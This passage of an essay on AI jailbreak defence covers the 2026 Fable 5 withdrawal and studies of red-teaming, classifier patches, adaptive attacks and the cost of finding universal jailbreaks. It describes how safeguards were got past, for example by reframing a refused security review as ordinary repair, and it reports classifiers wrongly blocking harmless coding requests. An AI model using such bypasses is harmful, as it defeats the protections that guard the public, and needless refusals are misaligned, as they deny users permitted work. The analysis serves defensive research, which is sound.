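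The guarantees cover only 239 small programs, which Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries with generated inputs in search of crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. There are vastly more such inputs than possible thousand-token prompts, but a proof can cover them all because "does not crash" has a precise meaning and the effect of every processor instruction is known.

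Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to become writing a specification that captures the property people care about. Nobody has yet written an adequate one for a chatbot's refusals. Making proofs easier to produce should help more with the conventional software around a model, such as the part of CaMeL that checks actions.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it over a reported jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had written a report on getting past the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive raised it with the administration. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls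 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records that the department let "certain trusted partners" return to Mythos 5 on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic showed the report to Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 had refused to review flawed code for security problems, but it did closely related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Both descriptions could fit the same output, since trying the attack may be a good way to test a repair.

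Moussouris thought that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It reported that internal and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most forbidden requests. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

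The government based its case on what the safeguards were protecting. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Nolan (2026) reported that officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks. Officials told WIRED that it must not be possible to get around the model's guardrails. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the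 risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the reported output was not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, and officials had reason to worry more about a flaw in the most capable model than about the same flaw in a lesser one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. The government has the weaker position on the remedy, because no developer knows how to build guardrails that nobody can circumvent. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that there had been any jailbreak but maintained that Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked.

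Anthropic's main technical change before July 1 was a patch. *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the company trained a new safeguard classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

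The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and obtained further ones, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Independent testing is better evidence than a developer's own word, but the published figure covers only one technique. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

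Even for that technique, the figure overstates the patch's effect, because when the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in the company's own tests. The patch therefore strengthened Fable 5's safeguards without putting the disputed output out of reach. Other jailbreaks already worked on Fable 5. The security company 0DIN had found that 11 previously known ones worked at launch, down from 91 on Opus 4.8, as Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*.

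## The case for repeated red-teaming and repair

People who defend repeated repair usually accept Anthropic's point that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. They argue that if no known design rules out jailbreaks, the practical aim is to make a successful attack take more effort than it is worth.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from that work, the last being that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Refusal training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but not impossible. The result doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find such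 a prompt, and the case for repeated repair depends on making that search difficult.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", rounds of red-teaming and repair that continue until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 language models. Ranum mocked this kind of loop, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't claim that it ends in a secure system. They concede that most models were still easy to jailbreak at the time of writing.

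*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* expresses the hope that prompt injection will become less damaging, as buffer overflows have since the early 2000s. It attributes that improvement to layered defences and secure design, so the comparison supports the critics at least as much as it supports patching. One of the paper's own cases combines patching with layered defence. An outdated component in a video-processing application let attackers reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and also cut it off from the network, so that the next flaw in it would do less harm.

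Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that security engineers already work with flaws they cannot fix. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors with no general remedy. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, engineers patch against specific attacks where they can, add safeguards that make other attacks harder, and avoid relying on any single defence.

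Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to work the same way and to record each class of flaw separately from the attacks that exploit it. A developer who blocked one attack then couldn't mark the whole class as closed. Alongside repair, they tell red teams to promote designs that don't need a perfectly secure model, and CaMeL is based on the same reasoning.

### Repairing more than the example

A repair is much more useful if it also blocks attacks that nobody has reported yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block six known types of jailbreak after seeing one example of each. They assumed that the developer would notice an attack only after it had succeeded.

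For each of the six types, they gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using these imitations to update the system. The best was to retrain the classifier that screened incoming prompts, using the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts. They then attacked the updated system with new examples of each type and with altered versions that had not appeared in the training data.

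Averaged over three models, retraining cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for new examples and by 93.6% for altered versions. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Filters that looked for patterns of text also worked well on new examples but did much worse on altered ones, as elspood's client found with its website.

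Retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts. Refusals might have risen more on other prompts, because the test prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the harmless ones used for retraining. Peng and colleagues also warn that repairing a model after a jailbreak is inadequate where a single answer could do great harm. They did not test the method against attackers who knew about it, but they warn that such attackers might find ways around it.

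*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a jailbreak detector works over months, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests collected from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past labels, with no new human ones, reduced misses over the period from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. This worked because the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed gradually. Retraining fails on completely new attacks, and the study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes practical attacks on the retraining process, so a developer who automates repair has to defend that process too.

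### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from the forbidden content, whereas retraining on imitations starts from a known trick. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers write down which categories of content to allow and which to forbid, then use this "constitution" to generate training examples. When a threat changes, they can change the rules and generate new examples. In the original design, one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the model's reply as it appeared. An attacker could disguise a request in many ways, but the reply still had to contain the dangerous information in some usable form.

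Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), an article by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, reports that only one attack fully succeeded against the first system in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. However, the system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use in practice.

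*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's further red-teaming uncovered two families of attack that worked because neither classifier examined the prompt and the reply together. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply in the context of the prompt. They later added a first check that needs very little compute, which uses the protected model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The change to a single classifier illustrates Errata Security's claim that designers learn from attacks, since the testers' discoveries led to a new design instead of two more patches.

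In each trial, testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older system in this comparison is a later build of the original that refuses less often.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
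|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single combined classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Latest version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the latest version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but one breach in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to establish that. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 breaches, and if the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight breaches in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that combining prompt and reply helped. However, the trials differed in their questions and rewards. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks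 for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The latest version refuses one request in 2,000, including requests it was right to refuse, so the rate of wrong refusals is even lower. But chemists and biologists probably run into refusals far more often than other users. The first check, which takes little compute, flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier did when the researchers tested each check alone. The overall rate is low partly because the forbidden subject is narrow. Few people ask about nerve agents, but many ask for help with code, where Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 caused more wrong refusals.

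### Whether repairs generalise

The results from Rapid Response are the most encouraging evidence that one repair can block many attacks. They conflict with an earlier 2024 finding by Anthropic researchers about many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on very long prompts. When the researchers trained the model further to resist the attack, it still worked with a longer prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that screening the model's output mitigates the same attack, so where a developer makes the repair may matter as much as how many examples the repair uses.

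*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Three of the twelve defences had trained models on known attacks, much as a developer does when patching. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard test but 96% of the adaptive ones. Attacks on circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues had combined with data filtering, succeeded every time. Separate detectors did little better, with three of the four failing more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who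 together beat every defence they faced. On a smaller set of the same tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These results weaken the defenders' case less than they appear to. Several of the defences were small research systems, and many addressed prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The tests did not include the constitutional classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

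Still, for Rapid Response, Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody adjusted them after seeing the retrained classifier. The 93.6% reduction shows that a repair can cover many variants of an attack, which in Anderson's model would greatly improve the defender's odds. It doesn't show what happens when an attacker studies the repair and looks for an unrelated attack.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers that partly favours repeated red-teaming. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed for classifiers too. They became meaningfully robust only when training generated new attacks against the model as it changed, and then only to the kind of attack used. Continual red-teaming is at least closer to this approach than patching against last year's jailbreaks, which repeats the method that failed.

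Commercial models show the same mixed results. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected jailbreak prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms, many of which still worked. In one set of tests, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But on chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber requests, Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3, and on some it was worse.

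### Whether attacks are getting more expensive

The best evidence that repair makes models harder to jailbreak comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's experts tested two leading models, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. They broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required them to invent a new jailbreak. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

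Two models are too few to show a trend, and the institute does not name them, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between developers. That difference can be large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, said that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A single model took about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric" and attributed the gains to deliberate investment by companies. The institute's data support that explanation, since models' scores on a test of scientific reasoning explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

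In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its researchers had built a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for about $330, and against the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. Seven hours of an expert's time could easily cost more. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's system.

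The low price does not include months of research. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The attack sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system and 800,000 to OpenAI's. The accounts used against OpenAI were exempt from bans, but an ordinary attacker's accounts would not be. If, for illustration, half of 660,000 queries triggered a warning and the provider closed an account after 100 warnings, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

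The institute therefore doubts that better classifiers alone will stop the attack, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific countermeasures. Automation has probably made a well-protected model much cheaper to break for someone who already has the tool and can avoid being banned. For everyone else, the evidence still suggests that the best-defended models have become harder to break.

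FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published dollar estimates in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
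|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two estimates come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests excluded attacks that adjust to a model's responses, including the institute's automated one. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a validation sample, so the counts are probably too low. Fable 5's score of zero is consistent with 0DIN's finding that 11 known jailbreaks worked on it at launch, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without passing FAR.AI's test for a universal one.

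The gap between the models shows that some developers have made common attacks much more expensive. It also limits what any one developer can achieve, because an attacker who wants information that all four models can supply will choose the one that costs $58 to break, however well the other developers repair theirs. Repair protects the public most when the best-defended model is also the only one with the dangerous ability.

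### Why a low success rate can mislead

Developers often report that known attacks now succeed only 1% or 2% of the time. These tests usually use attacks that worked on earlier models, which developers have had time to train against. An average also hides the attacks that matter most. If 1,000 jailbreaks have an average success rate of 1%, each might work once in a hundred tries, or ten might work every time while the other 990 never do. In the second case, an attacker needs only one of the ten and can share it.

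AI security researcher Javier Rando criticised the academic side of this habit in a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, a series run by a machine learning conference. Rando thinks jailbreak research has become a competition for slightly higher success rates, and that researchers should look for new kinds of vulnerability. Showing that a small change defeats a patch contributes little, in Rando's view, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. This is reasonable advice about what to publish, but one of the most useful things a developer can learn is whether a small change defeats a patch. The Rapid Response results suggest that patches vary a great deal in how well they withstand such changes.

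Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works, making it easy for outsiders to attack, and not relying on automated graders alone, since attacks can fool those too. Together with the problems in the other studies, their advice suggests what a developer should report about a repair:

- the success rate of the best attack on each subject, as well as the average;
- how many hours, attempts and dollars the testers spent, including the cost of building their tools;
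- whether they could study the repaired system and change their attacks in response;
- how often it refuses harmless requests, especially from people who work close to the forbidden subject.

Outsiders can rarely collect these figures. Rando accepts that commercial systems have become more robust in practice, but thinks most of the improvement comes from closed systems with many hidden components. When an attack on such a system fails, an outside tester often cannot tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the request, or the provider had flagged the account.
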